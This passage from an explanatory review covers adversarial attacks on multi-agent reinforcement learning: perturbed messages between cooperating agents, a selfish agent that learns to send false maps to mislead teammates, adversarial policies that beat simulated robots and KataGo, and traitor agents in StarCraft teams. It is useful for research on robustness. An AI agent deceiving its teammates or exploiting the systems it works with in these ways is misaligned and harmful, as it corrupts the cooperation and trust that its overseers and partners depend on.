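Suppose car 2 uses attention, and the signatures of cars 1, 3 and 4 match its query with scores of 2, 0 and 0. The formula then gives car 1 a weight of 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. This example omits car 2's own message, which TarMAC also includes. The warning now dominates, and c is 0.74. But an attacker who controls car 4 can change its signature to raise its score from 0 to 4. Car 4's weight becomes 0.87 and c drops to 0.11, although car 4 still sends a truthful value of 0. With averaging, it would have had to send a number below −0.3.

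| Case | c | Q(brake) | Q(accelerate) | Car 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, all honest | 0.40 | 5 | 4.0 | Brake |
| Averaging, car 1 sends 0.5 | 0.27 | 5 | 5.3 | Accelerate |
| Attention, all honest | 0.74 | 5 | 0.6 | Brake |
| Attention, car 4 changes its signature | 0.11 | 5 | 6.9 | Accelerate |

In NDQ, an attacker may not need to send anything. If car 1 normally stays silent when the road is clear, the attacker can make the road look clear by suppressing the one number that means danger.

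Xue and colleagues recorded a flip of this kind in a *StarCraft II* battle with NDQ. One honest agent had eight possible actions, and the third had the highest value. After a compromised teammate altered its message, the first action had the highest value instead, and the honest agent made a worse choice.

### Senders, interceptors and limits

The same false numbers can reach car 2 in two ways. A compromised car 1 can send them itself, or an interceptor can alter car 1's message on the way. Cryptographic signatures can reveal the interceptor's change, but they don't help against a compromised sender, because it can validly sign false numbers. Standen and colleagues also distinguish altering a message from injecting an extra one.

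Threat models differ in how they limit an attacker's changes to a message. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, cap how much the attacker can change each number in the message. They argue that small changes may be the most dangerous even when the attacker is free to send anything, because nobody can tell the altered message from an honest one. In Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, messages consist of bits, and the attacker incurs a penalty for each bit it flips. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set no limit on the changes.

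An attacker can send a false message to the whole team or to one target agent. A broadcast message can do more damage, but it gives every teammate evidence of the attack. A message to a single target can be tailored to that agent's situation. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Sun and colleagues, in which at most half of the messages reaching the target are false. This limit matters for defences because the target always receives at least as many honest messages as false ones.

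| Study | Who alters the messages | Access to the agents' networks | Limit on the change | Who receives the false message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Compromised sender | None, but practice against the team | Penalty on the squared change | Teammates, through the usual protocol |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Self-interested sender | Gradients through the teammates' networks | None | Teammates within range |
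| Tu and colleagues | Compromised sender | Full, or a substitute network | At most 0.1 for each number | One target agent |
| Wu and colleagues | Interceptor | None, only recordings | Penalty on flipped bits | The whole team |
| Standen and colleagues | Interceptor | Full | Distance of at most 1 for each message | One target agent per attacked step |

### Learning to attack from the team's losses

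Xue and colleagues first trained a normal team, then picked one agent at random and gave it a third policy beside its action and message policies. This adversarial policy takes in the agent's history, its incoming messages and the message it was about to send, and outputs a perturbation δ. The agent then transmits

mᵃᵈᵛ = mᵒᵘᵗ + δ

or, in another version, a weighted mixture of the honest message and δ. The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in limited steps, and maximises

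E[ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.5, 1.5) A) ] − 0.001 × E[ (mᵒᵘᵗ − mᵃᵈᵛ)² ]

The advantage A is how much better a perturbation turned out for the attacker than expected. The term ρ compares how likely the new and old versions of the policy are to choose that perturbation. The clipping prevents one update from changing the policy too much. The last term is the penalty for altering the message.

The compromised agent keeps its normal action policy, so it behaves like an honest teammate. If there are several attackers, they don't coordinate, since contact might expose them.

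Xue and colleagues tested the attack on CommNet in a hunting game on a 7×7 grid. Three predators, each seeing only the nine squares around it, chase six prey for up to 60 steps. Two predators must strike together to catch a prey, which earns the team 10 points. In one version there is no penalty for a failed attempt, and in the other the team loses half a point. The attack reduced the team's return by 40% in the first version and by 33% in the second. Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker once the return had reached a preset level, 23 points in the first version and 20 in the second, so these percentages don't show the largest drop the attack could cause.

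TarMAC's results on Traffic Junction are easier to judge because Das and colleagues had measured how cars perform there without messages:

| Success rate | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| TarMAC, no attack | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| TarMAC under attack | 87.2% ± 4.7 | 88.8% ± 7.3 |
| No communication (Das and colleagues) | 84.9% | 74.1% |

On the easy task, the attack removed 12.7 of the 15 percentage points that communication had added, so the cars did little better than they would have without communication. On the hard task, it removed about 6 of 21 points, but this drop is uncertain because the 95% interval under attack includes the success rate without the attack. The comparison is rough because two research groups trained the teams separately.

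NDQ's win rate also fell sharply in two *StarCraft II* battles. In one of them, two fighting units depend on a scout's reports because only the scout has the enemy's location. In slightly larger teams with two compromised agents, the attackers needed less training to do damage.

The experiment shows that false messages can do serious harm even when the sender's action policy is unchanged, but it doesn't establish that the messages are hard to notice. A perturbation of 3 units lowers the attacker's objective by only 3² × 0.001 = 0.009, while spoiling one catch in the hunting game takes 10 points from the team, so the penalty hardly restrains the attacker. When Xue and colleagues plotted some of the attacked NDQ messages, they found them quite different from the originals.

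### Misleading messages from a selfish agent

An agent can learn to mislead its teammates even if nobody rewards it for harming them. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team on a grid and then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward. The teammates' policies stayed fixed. The selfish agent, n, improved its parameters θₙ along the gradient

E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) × Aₙ ]

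where the sum runs over all agents, z stands for their observations, Aₙ is the selfish agent's own advantage, and ∇ is taken with respect to θₙ. Its messages affect the other agents' action probabilities πⱼ, so the update makes it more likely that they will do whatever benefits agent n.

In two of the three tasks, agents earn points by being the first to enter a square, so every square a teammate takes is lost to the others. In the third, 16 agents try to reach separate destinations without occupying the same square. The average returns were:

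| Task | Teammates before the replacement | Teammates, selfish agent silent | Teammates, selfish agent sending | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a map | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Covering one side of a map | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reaching destinations | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112%. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on honest messages to see what the selfish agent was sending. The decoder could reconstruct what the cooperative agents had seen, but it produced false maps from the selfish agent's messages. The teammates still read messages in the old way, and their internal estimates of which squares the team had covered became wrong, which suggests that the selfish agent was misleading them and had not just invented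 a different code.

The deception needed a conflict of interest and teammates who couldn't adapt. When the teammates resumed training alongside the selfish agent, they recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent ended up earning less than it had when silent. When the agents didn't compete for the same squares, its messages made no difference. Xue and colleagues later described this work as deception by random noise, which understates it, because the selfish agent had learned its messages from reward.

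### Small changes and honest teammates

A much stricter limit on the change can still leave an attacker with a lot of power. Tu and colleagues studied vehicles that share what they perceive, a setting without reinforcement learning. Each car's network converts its laser scan into a map of intermediate features and sends this map to the other cars, which combine the maps to detect vehicles they can't see themselves. The attacker knows the networks and may change each number in its own map by at most 0.1. It uses gradients to choose changes that hide real objects and create false ones.

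Average precision is a detection score from 0 to 100. In the following results, one car in each group is compromised:

| Cars | Graph network, no attack | Graph network, attacked | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 89.3 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 41.8 |

Adding honest cars dilutes the false message. In the junction example, suppose three more cars join and each sends 0.4. The average remains 0.4, but car 1 must now lower its message by 0.6 instead of 0.3 to make car 2 accelerate. This works because the new cars have evidence of their own. If they saw nothing and sent 0, the average would fall to 0.2, and car 2 would accelerate without any attack. The cars in Tu and colleagues' experiment have overlapping views, but if only one scout can see the enemy, no teammate can correct its message.

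Dilution also weakens with more attackers. With six cars, the graph network scored 76.2 against one attacker, 54.5 against two and 35.1 against three that planned their changes together. It still scored 51.6 against three that planned separately. Attackers that avoid contact with one another, as Xue and colleagues assume, may therefore gain secrecy but do much less damage.

Random changes are far less harmful than deliberately chosen ones. Uniform noise within the same limit of 0.1 had no effect on detection. Xue and colleagues likewise saw no obvious drop in performance at the start of training, when their attacker's messages were still close to random. A team that tolerates random noise in its messages may still be defenceless against an attacker who chooses the changes.

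### Attacking without access to the networks

An attacker who can't inspect the networks can try to build a substitute. Tu and colleagues trained one on the same task and used it to compute the perturbations, but these barely affected the original, which still scored 81.3 with two cars. Two networks can perform the same task but encode features differently, so a change that disrupts one has little effect on the other. The attack worked better when the attacker could also eavesdrop on real messages and train the substitute to produce similar ones. This lowered the score to 72.5, still far above the 7.6 that resulted when the attacker had full access.

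Xue and colleagues' attacker doesn't need a copy, since it learns by trying perturbations on the team and watching the reward. Wu and colleagues object that in practice someone would notice this. Their interceptor trains entirely on recordings of what the robots observed, sent and did:

1. For each robot, it trains an imitation policy that predicts the robot's action from its observation and incoming messages.
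2. It has no access to the true reward, so it gives itself a high reward when the robots take actions that the imitation policies consider unlikely. This assumes that the robots normally act well, so that unusual behaviour is probably bad behaviour.
3. It trains a critic, a network that estimates how much of this reward will follow from the robots' actions over time.
4. It trains an attack policy to choose which bits to flip, using the imitation policies to predict how the robots will respond and paying a penalty for every flip.

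The robots exchange 16-bit messages. In one task, two blind robots have to catch a moving prey using only reports from three scouts. The attack drove them away from the prey by flipping about 7.5% of the bits. In another task, the robots can see the prey when it is close. Random flips had almost no effect in that task, however many bits changed, because the robots could also rely on their own observations. Flips chosen by the attacker still misled them.

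Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on small physical robots and compared it with the same number of random flips. The blind robots' average reward was −0.71 under attack and −0.18 with random flips. In the third task, a listener has to drive to a coloured goal that only its partner knows. Its average reward was −0.43 under attack, against −0.21 with random flips, and it never reached the goal. These averages come from only three episodes per condition. Wu and colleagues report that the attack reduced reward by 201% relative to random flipping in the physical tests, but percentages exaggerate the difference when rewards are so close to zero. Still, the rewards show that an interceptor can do real damage with recordings alone, if it can collect enough of them and the robots keep behaving as they did when it made them.

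### Choosing the message, the agent and the moment

Earlier attackers mostly picked the messages to alter arbitrarily or took whatever the compromised agent was sending. Standen and colleagues ask which messages, which target agent and which moments would give an interceptor the most damage for the fewest changes. Their attacker has full access to the networks, and it rates the message from agent j to agent i by how strongly the attack's loss function L responds to it:

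P(i, j) = Σₖ | ∂L / ∂mⱼₖ |

where mⱼₖ is the k-th number in the message. It selects the few messages with the highest ratings, targets the agent for which these ratings add up to the most, and attacks only when the total exceeds a threshold.

The loss function defines what counts as a successful attack. The usual one makes the agent's best action less likely, but the second-best may be nearly as good. If the values of three actions are 5, 4.9 and −3, a switch from the first to the second barely hurts the team. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. One pushes the agent towards the action it values least. The other favours each action in proportion to how much worse it looks than the best one, which does less damage but is more likely to change the agent's action.

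Standen and colleagues compared these attacks with older timing rules in thirty scenarios, which combined five environments, two communication methods and three attack rates. The new attacks did best in half of the scenarios, where they reported an average advantage of 42%. Choosing messages by rating worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the thirty scenarios, but many of these results were near-ties.

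The results from the large Traffic Junction show where the gains came from. Here the cars shared their full observations, and each attack altered messages at about a quarter of the steps:

| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | −28.2 |
| Usual loss, random messages | −31.1 |
| Usual loss, highest-rated messages | −31.1 |
| Weighted loss, random messages | −164.2 |
| Weighted loss, highest-rated messages | −169.8 |

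Nearly all the extra damage came from the choice of loss function. Selecting the messages added little, though it made a clearer difference in a version of the hunting game with diagonal moves. In the large Traffic Junction, the new attacks were no longer the most damaging when the interceptor attacked at about three quarters of the steps. An older rule, which attacks when the gap between an agent's best and worst actions is large, then lowered the return to −261.1, compared with −190.4 for the weighted loss.

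One of the older rules changed the target's action at every attacked step in the large Traffic Junction, but the return fell only from −28.2 to about −29. An attack can therefore change an agent's decisions without much harming the team, so a study that reports only how often decisions change can greatly overstate the danger.

The communication method mattered even more than the attack. Agents using RIAL, a method introduced in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, chose from four messages, and most attacks hardly affected them. The lowest return in the large Traffic Junction was −32.8, compared with −25.8 without an attack. This is partly because each RIAL message is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the nearest two messages are 2 apart, while the attacker may move a message by at most 1. The attacker can therefore distort a message but can't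 turn it into another valid one. A compromised sender doesn't face this limit, because it can send any of the four messages.

Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task with shared observations, the return rose from 1.56 to 2.04 under one of the older attacks. Standen and colleagues had assumed that their agents were well trained, in which case changing an agent's best action could not improve the result. They concede that this assumption doesn't hold.

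## How actions inform other agents and how they are used to attack

Teammates that don't exchange messages give an attacker none to alter, but they still watch one another. To learn from a teammate's behaviour, an agent has to infer what the teammate has seen from its actions. An attacker who controls the teammate can exploit that inference. Such attacks have beaten simulated robots and superhuman Go programs, and one lured a small physical robot away from its group.

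### From an action to a belief

A belief is the probability that an agent assigns to something it can't observe, such as the pedestrian whom the parked van hides from car 2. Suppose the junction is busier than in the earlier example, and take a new set of invented figures. Car 2 then reads car 1's braking in three steps:

1. It starts from a prior belief. Pedestrians are present on 20% of approaches, so the prior is 20%.
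2. It asks how likely the braking is under each hypothesis. From training, car 2 has learned that car 1 brakes on 90% of approaches with a pedestrian and on 10% of approaches without one.
3. It multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and compares the results.

P(pedestrian | braking) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods affects the update. Braking is nine times as likely with a pedestrian as without one, so seeing car 1 brake raises the odds of a pedestrian from 1:4 to 9:4. If car 1 drives on instead, car 2's belief that there is a pedestrian falls from 20% to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3%. Car 2 therefore learns something whether car 1 brakes or drives on. On average, it gains about 0.36 bits of information per approach, half of the 0.72 bits it would need to be certain.

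Learned behaviour can carry a similar amount of information. The pursuers in the chase from *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* had no messages. They began training faster than the evader and gradually lost that advantage, which forced them to cooperate. They eventually caught an evader twice as fast as themselves, while pursuers using other methods failed when only slightly slower than the evader. The paper reports that one pursuer's position influenced its partner's behaviour by up to 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods. This measures the partner's response, so it is only indirect evidence of what the partner has inferred.

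Car 2's likelihoods are accurate only while car 1 behaves as it did in training. If an attacker makes car 1 brake on every approach, the braking carries no information, so car 2's belief should stay at 20%, but car 2 still raises it to 69%.

### What it costs to signal by braking

Braking takes time, so car 1 should brake for car 2's benefit only if the information is worth the delay. Suppose the team loses 5 points whenever car 2 slows down early. If there is a pedestrian and car 2 hasn't slowed down, it has to make an emergency stop, which loses the team 10 points. Car 2 should then slow down whenever it believes the probability of a pedestrian is above 50%.

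If car 2 ignores car 1, its belief stays at 20% and it drives on, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If it watches car 1, it slows down on the 26% of approaches where car 1 brakes. It needs an emergency stop on the 2% where there is a pedestrian but car 1 doesn't brake. The expected cost is

0.26 × 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.5

so watching saves half a point per approach. The team pays nothing for this information, because car 1 was braking for its own reasons anyway.

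Deliberate signals differ because the action itself can lose points. Suppose that on the remaining 2% of approaches, the pedestrian is out of car 1's way, so car 1 has no need to brake. If it brakes anyway, car 2 slows down early and saves the team 5 points. The team comes out ahead only if car 1's delay loses fewer than 5 points. A radio warning that carried no penalty would save the same 5 points without delaying car 1.

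Car 2 could allow for the possibility that car 1 is compromised and brakes on every approach. If car 2 gives this a 10% chance, seeing car 1 brake raises its belief to only 54%, and it still slows down. If it gives this a 20% chance, its belief reaches only 45%, and it ignores car 1's braking altogether. That protects car 2 from false signals, but it also loses the honest ones that would have helped it.

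### Rewarding agents for informing their partners

Agents that receive only the team's reward may never discover that an action could inform a partner. Using an action as a signal doesn't help until the partner can interpret it, and the partner has no reason to learn to interpret it until it carries information. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with policy belief learning. Each agent has two neural networks. The belief module estimates the partner's private information from the partner's past actions, and the policy module chooses actions using that estimate and the agent's own observations.

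Training alternates between the two. The agents play with their current policies, and the belief module learns from the recorded games, in which the private information is available as the correct answer. Then the policies improve while the belief module stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. During the policy phase, an agent earns an extra reward for improving its partner's belief:

r_c = KL(x ‖ b*) − KL(x ‖ b′)

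Here x is the truth, b′ is the partner's belief after the action, and b* is the most accurate belief the partner has held so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a belief is from the truth. When x is one item from a list of possibilities, the formula simplifies to log(b′(x) / b*(x)). At the junction, braking for a pedestrian raises car 2's belief in the truth from 20% to 69% and gives car 1 a reward of log(0.69 / 0.20) ≈ 1.24. Braking for no reason lowers car 2's belief in the truth from 80% to 31% and gives car 1 a penalty of about 0.96. Because the formula compares b′ with b*, an agent can't collect the reward repeatedly by confusing its partner and then correcting the confusion.

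The agent's total reward is r = r_e + α r_c, where r_e comes from the task and r_c rewards the agent for moving its partner's belief toward the truth. The weight α sets how much delay car 1 will accept to inform car 2. A negative α would reward an agent for moving its partner's belief away from the truth.

Tian and colleagues first tested policy belief learning on a small card game. Two players each hold one of two cards, and the first player's action has to reveal its card so that the second can respond correctly. The method came close to the best possible score and did much better than an ordinary learning algorithm.

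They then turned to bidding in bridge, where partners describe their hands through bids. A bid names a trump suit and a number of tricks, and the last bid commits the pair to winning that many. Sharing information has a drawback here too, because every new bid must be higher than the one before, so each informative bid leaves less room to stop at a safe contract. In the test, the opponents always passed, so only one pair was bidding.

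In a recorded auction, one player passed, and its partner lowered its estimate of that player's strength in every suit. The partner then bid one club, and the first player raised its estimate of the partner's clubs. When the first player answered with one heart, the partner raised its estimate of the first player's hearts.

On 30,000 test deals, agents that ignored their partner learned faster at first, but policy belief learning overtook them after about 400 rounds of training. Agents with a belief module but no reward for informing learned more slowly later in training. Both results are averages over six training runs. Agents that could remember only the latest bid also scored lower, probably because the order of the bids carries information.

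In the third test, a guide knows which of three landmarks a listener should go to but can't send messages. Both receive a reward that depends only on the listener's distance from the goal. This time the two agents had separate belief modules, so the guide used its own as a stand-in for the listener's. With the extra reward, the guide learned to move towards the goal and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to a point between the three landmarks. Signalling is easy in this task because the guide's movements don't directly reduce the team's reward.

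### Using hints as a code

In policy belief learning, agents work out for themselves what an action means, whereas the Implicit Channel Protocol fixes in advance what each scouting action, such as a hint, stands for. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* compared agents using the protocol with agents that learned in the usual way.

In the game *Guessing Numbers*, each of three agents has a digit that only the other two can see. Each digit is made up of seven segments, as on a pocket calculator. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or gives a hint, which reveals whether one segment of a teammate's digit is lit. A correct guess earns 10 points and a hint deducts 0.1. Agents using the protocol needed about 8.6 turns per game, compared with 12.4 for agents without it. Three of those turns are guesses, so the number of hints fell from about 9.4 to 5.6.

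The gain comes from using the choice of hint as well as its content. The state of one segment carries at most one bit, but the choice among 14 hints, seven for each teammate, can carry up to log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. All the methods eventually learned to guess correctly, so the shorter games added only about 0.4 points each.

Agents give up more to send hints in *Revealing Goals*. Four agents move around a 5×5 grid, and each can see the others' goals but not its own. At every step an agent can either move or reveal a neighbouring square, so an agent that informs its teammates gets no closer to its own goal on that step. The protocol still scored 2.17 times as much as the ordinary methods in 50-step games.

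The most elaborate code was for four-player Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. A single hint carried a separate message for each of the three receivers. The method comes from a puzzle about guessing the colour of one's own hat. Suppose there are eight code words and the receivers should get the messages 3, 5 and 6. The sender adds them up, divides by eight and gives the hint that stands for the remainder:

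(3 + 5 + 6) mod 8 = 6

The first receiver sees the other two players' cards and works out that their messages must be 5 and 6. It subtracts their sum from the hint and gets (6 − 11) mod 8 = 3. The other two do the same and recover 5 and 6.

With this code the agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25 in the best of several training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The best earlier learning method in the comparison scored 23.81, and a program that searches ahead during play had reached 24.96. The code's arithmetic also allows one false hint to corrupt all three messages. If a compromised player gives the hint for 7 instead of 6, the receivers decode 4, 6 and 7.

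### Misleading the target and damaging the task

Suppose a compromised car 1 stops for no reason. Its own delay lowers the team return by 2 points, which is direct damage, and misleading car 2 into slowing down lowers it by another 5. The team return shows only the total loss of 7.

An attacker's actions can harm a target agent directly or through what the target observes. An experimenter can separate the two by repeating the attack with a target that can't see the attacker. Any damage that remains is direct. The test also needs a comparison with an honest agent in the attacker's place, because a target that can't see the other agent also loses information it could have used.

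In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this test on simulated humanoid robots. They chose competitive games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in cooperative tasks such as driving, where Car 2 can reason perfectly and still slow down for a false stop. A policy for a competitive game should already account for a hostile opponent.

In the main game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained against many earlier versions of its opponent. The attacker controls the blocker and can't alter what the runner's sensors report except by moving. It also has no access to the runner's network, but it can play against the runner as often as it likes. Because the runner's policy π stays fixed, the attacker can treat the runner as part of the environment:

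T′(s, a) = T(s, a, a_runner), with a_runner drawn from π

This turns a two-player game into an ordinary single-agent problem. Gleave and colleagues solved it with PPO, the same algorithm that Xue and colleagues used to attack messages. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

The resulting blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The blocker's win rates were:

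| Blocker | Runner can see the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

The researchers hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. As expected, this made a normal blocker more successful, but it made the attacker almost harmless. The attacker was a much smaller physical obstacle than a normal blocker, so its 86% success rate came almost entirely from what the runner saw.

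Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games against the same runner, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. The trained blocker had learned postures that were harmful as well as unfamiliar. These postures produced activity in the runner's network that was quite unlike its activity against a normal opponent.

In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than a normal wrestler did.

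The attack was also much weaker when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had expected this, because the attacker controls only 15 of the numbers that the target observes, compared with 24 for the human-like robots. The result supports their explanation, but four-legged robots are also harder to knock off balance, which could also explain the weaker attack.

Retraining the runner against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had. They did so by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, rather than by misleading it, which retraining had made harder.

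### Attacks on Go programs

The simulated runners and wrestlers were not very capable, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to enclose territory and capturing groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo had learned by playing against itself.

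The attacker could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's parameters. It trained against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It chose each move by searching possible continuations, using KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo passed too soon, then passed as well and won on points under the scoring rules for which KataGo had been trained. The attacker's training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

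They then trained a second attacker against the protected version. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This attack needed about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it still worked when KataGo searched very deeply:

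| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the passing rule. At 4,096 positions per move it was already much stronger than the best human players, and at 10 million it can take more than an hour to choose a move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker was a poor player that lost to human amateurs, so it could win only through KataGo's mistakes. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, normally a decisive advantage. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong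 Go programs.

KataGo was misled in a different way from car 2. Car 2 can't see the pedestrian, so a false stop can leave even a perfect reasoner with the wrong belief. In Go the whole board is visible, and a perfect player couldn't lose to an attacker this weak. KataGo lost because it misjudged positions that rarely came up when it played against itself. Better judgement could in principle stop attacks like the one on KataGo, but car 2 still couldn't tell whether an ordinary-looking stop was honest.

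Better judgement has been hard to train even in Go. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The original attacker's win rate soon collapsed, and it won none of its 50 games against one of the later versions. After further training against the improved program, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

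Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own training, which had continued and now covered more positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different design. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this led it to misjudge large groups. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence:

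| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' training, December 2023 | Stones given away | 512 | 91% |
| Developers' training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developers' training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
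| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first attack in the table was new. KataGo gave away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position kept it from doing so. The other attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that the variations hardly matter to a human defender, yet a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to another. Since changing the network didn't help, they suspect that self-play training is a more likely cause of the weakness.

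Protecting KataGo against a known attack took little computing, and some new attacks failed when the program searched more deeply, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But none of the three defences withstood every newly trained attacker, and as of mid-2024 the vulnerability remained. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might remove it. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training.

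### Turning one member against its team

KataGo and the runner faced opponents. In a team, the honest agents have learned to rely on one another, so an attacker who controls one member can do direct damage by having it not do its job. To show that the attacker also misled the others, an experiment has to rule out the missing work as the full explanation for the damage.

*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) removed part of the problem by adding traitors to a *StarCraft II* team instead of converting existing members. Six or eight honest soldiers still faced the same number of enemies, so the team hadn't lost any fighters. The traitors couldn't shoot their teammates but could bump into them. They received the team's reward with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for pushing the honest soldiers into unfamiliar positions.

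The traitors learned to collide with their teammates at the start of a battle, then move back and forth at the edge of the soldiers' field of view. The collisions did direct damage by breaking up the formation, while the later movements changed what the soldiers saw. The team had won nearly all its battles without traitors. Trained traitors reduced its win rate more than traitors that stood still or moved at random, so the harm didn't come only from having an extra soldier in the way. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the collisions from that of the misleading movements.

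Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack specifically to change what the honest members do. The attacker controls one agent, which it can't choose, and knows neither the others' networks nor their rewards. In training it can see the full state of the environment, but when it attacks it has only its own observations. Its training has four parts:

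1. A prediction network learns to forecast each honest agent's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions.
2. A second learning agent, the oracle, chooses a harmful target action for each honest agent. It learns by trial and error which combination of actions does the team the most damage.
3. The attacker receives a bonus when its behaviour makes the predicted actions match those targets.
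4. PPO trains the attacker's policy on the sum of its ordinary reward and this bonus.

The combined reward is

r = r_attack + λ × Σᵢ Iᵢ

where r_attack rewards the attacker for damage to the task, Iᵢ is its influence on honest agent i, and λ sets the balance. When agents choose from a list of actions, Li and colleagues define influence as the negative distance between the predicted action probabilities pᵢ and certainty of the target action a*ᵢ. The distance adds up the differences over all actions, so the definition reduces to

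Iᵢ = −2 × (1 − pᵢ(a*ᵢ))

Suppose the oracle wants car 2 to accelerate. If the probability that car 2 accelerates is 0.3, the influence term is −1.4. If the attacker's behaviour raises that probability to 0.9, the term improves to −0.2.

A more obvious measure would be the mutual information between the attacker's action and the honest agent's next action. Li and colleagues rejected it because an attacker can increase the mutual information without influencing anyone, by fitting its actions to what the others were already going to do. In one of their robot tasks, an attacker trained with that measure did less damage than Gleave and colleagues' simpler attack.

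The oracle is there because an action that harms a team may look reasonable on its own. In one *StarCraft II* battle, the attacked team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, so the first group had to fight alone. The soldiers also fired at different enemies instead of eliminating them one by one. Shooting at any one of those enemies would have been sensible if the other soldiers had shot at it too.

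Li and colleagues compared their attack with four earlier ones in twelve simulated tasks, six in *StarCraft II* and six in which several agents control the joints of one robot. Averaged over five training runs, their attack did the most damage in ten of the tasks. These results measure total damage, including any the compromised agent did directly rather than by misleading its teammates. In the robot tasks, that agent is physically part of the body it is trying to slow down. In *StarCraft II*, it also weakened the team without deceiving anyone, by moving close to the enemy and getting itself killed.

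The physical test gives clearer evidence of influence. Ten small wheeled robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and the attacker controlled one of them. The attacker's reward increased with the distances between all the robots, so it could earn a high reward just by driving its robot away. Under the earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away while the honest ones gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one honest robot left the main group and joined the compromised one.

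Each attack ran ten times on the physical robots, and the new one scored significantly higher than all the others. Part of that score reflects the attacker's own distance from the group, but the attacker also led one honest robot to follow it. Most of the group still met as intended.

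## Whether attacks through actions are easy to detect

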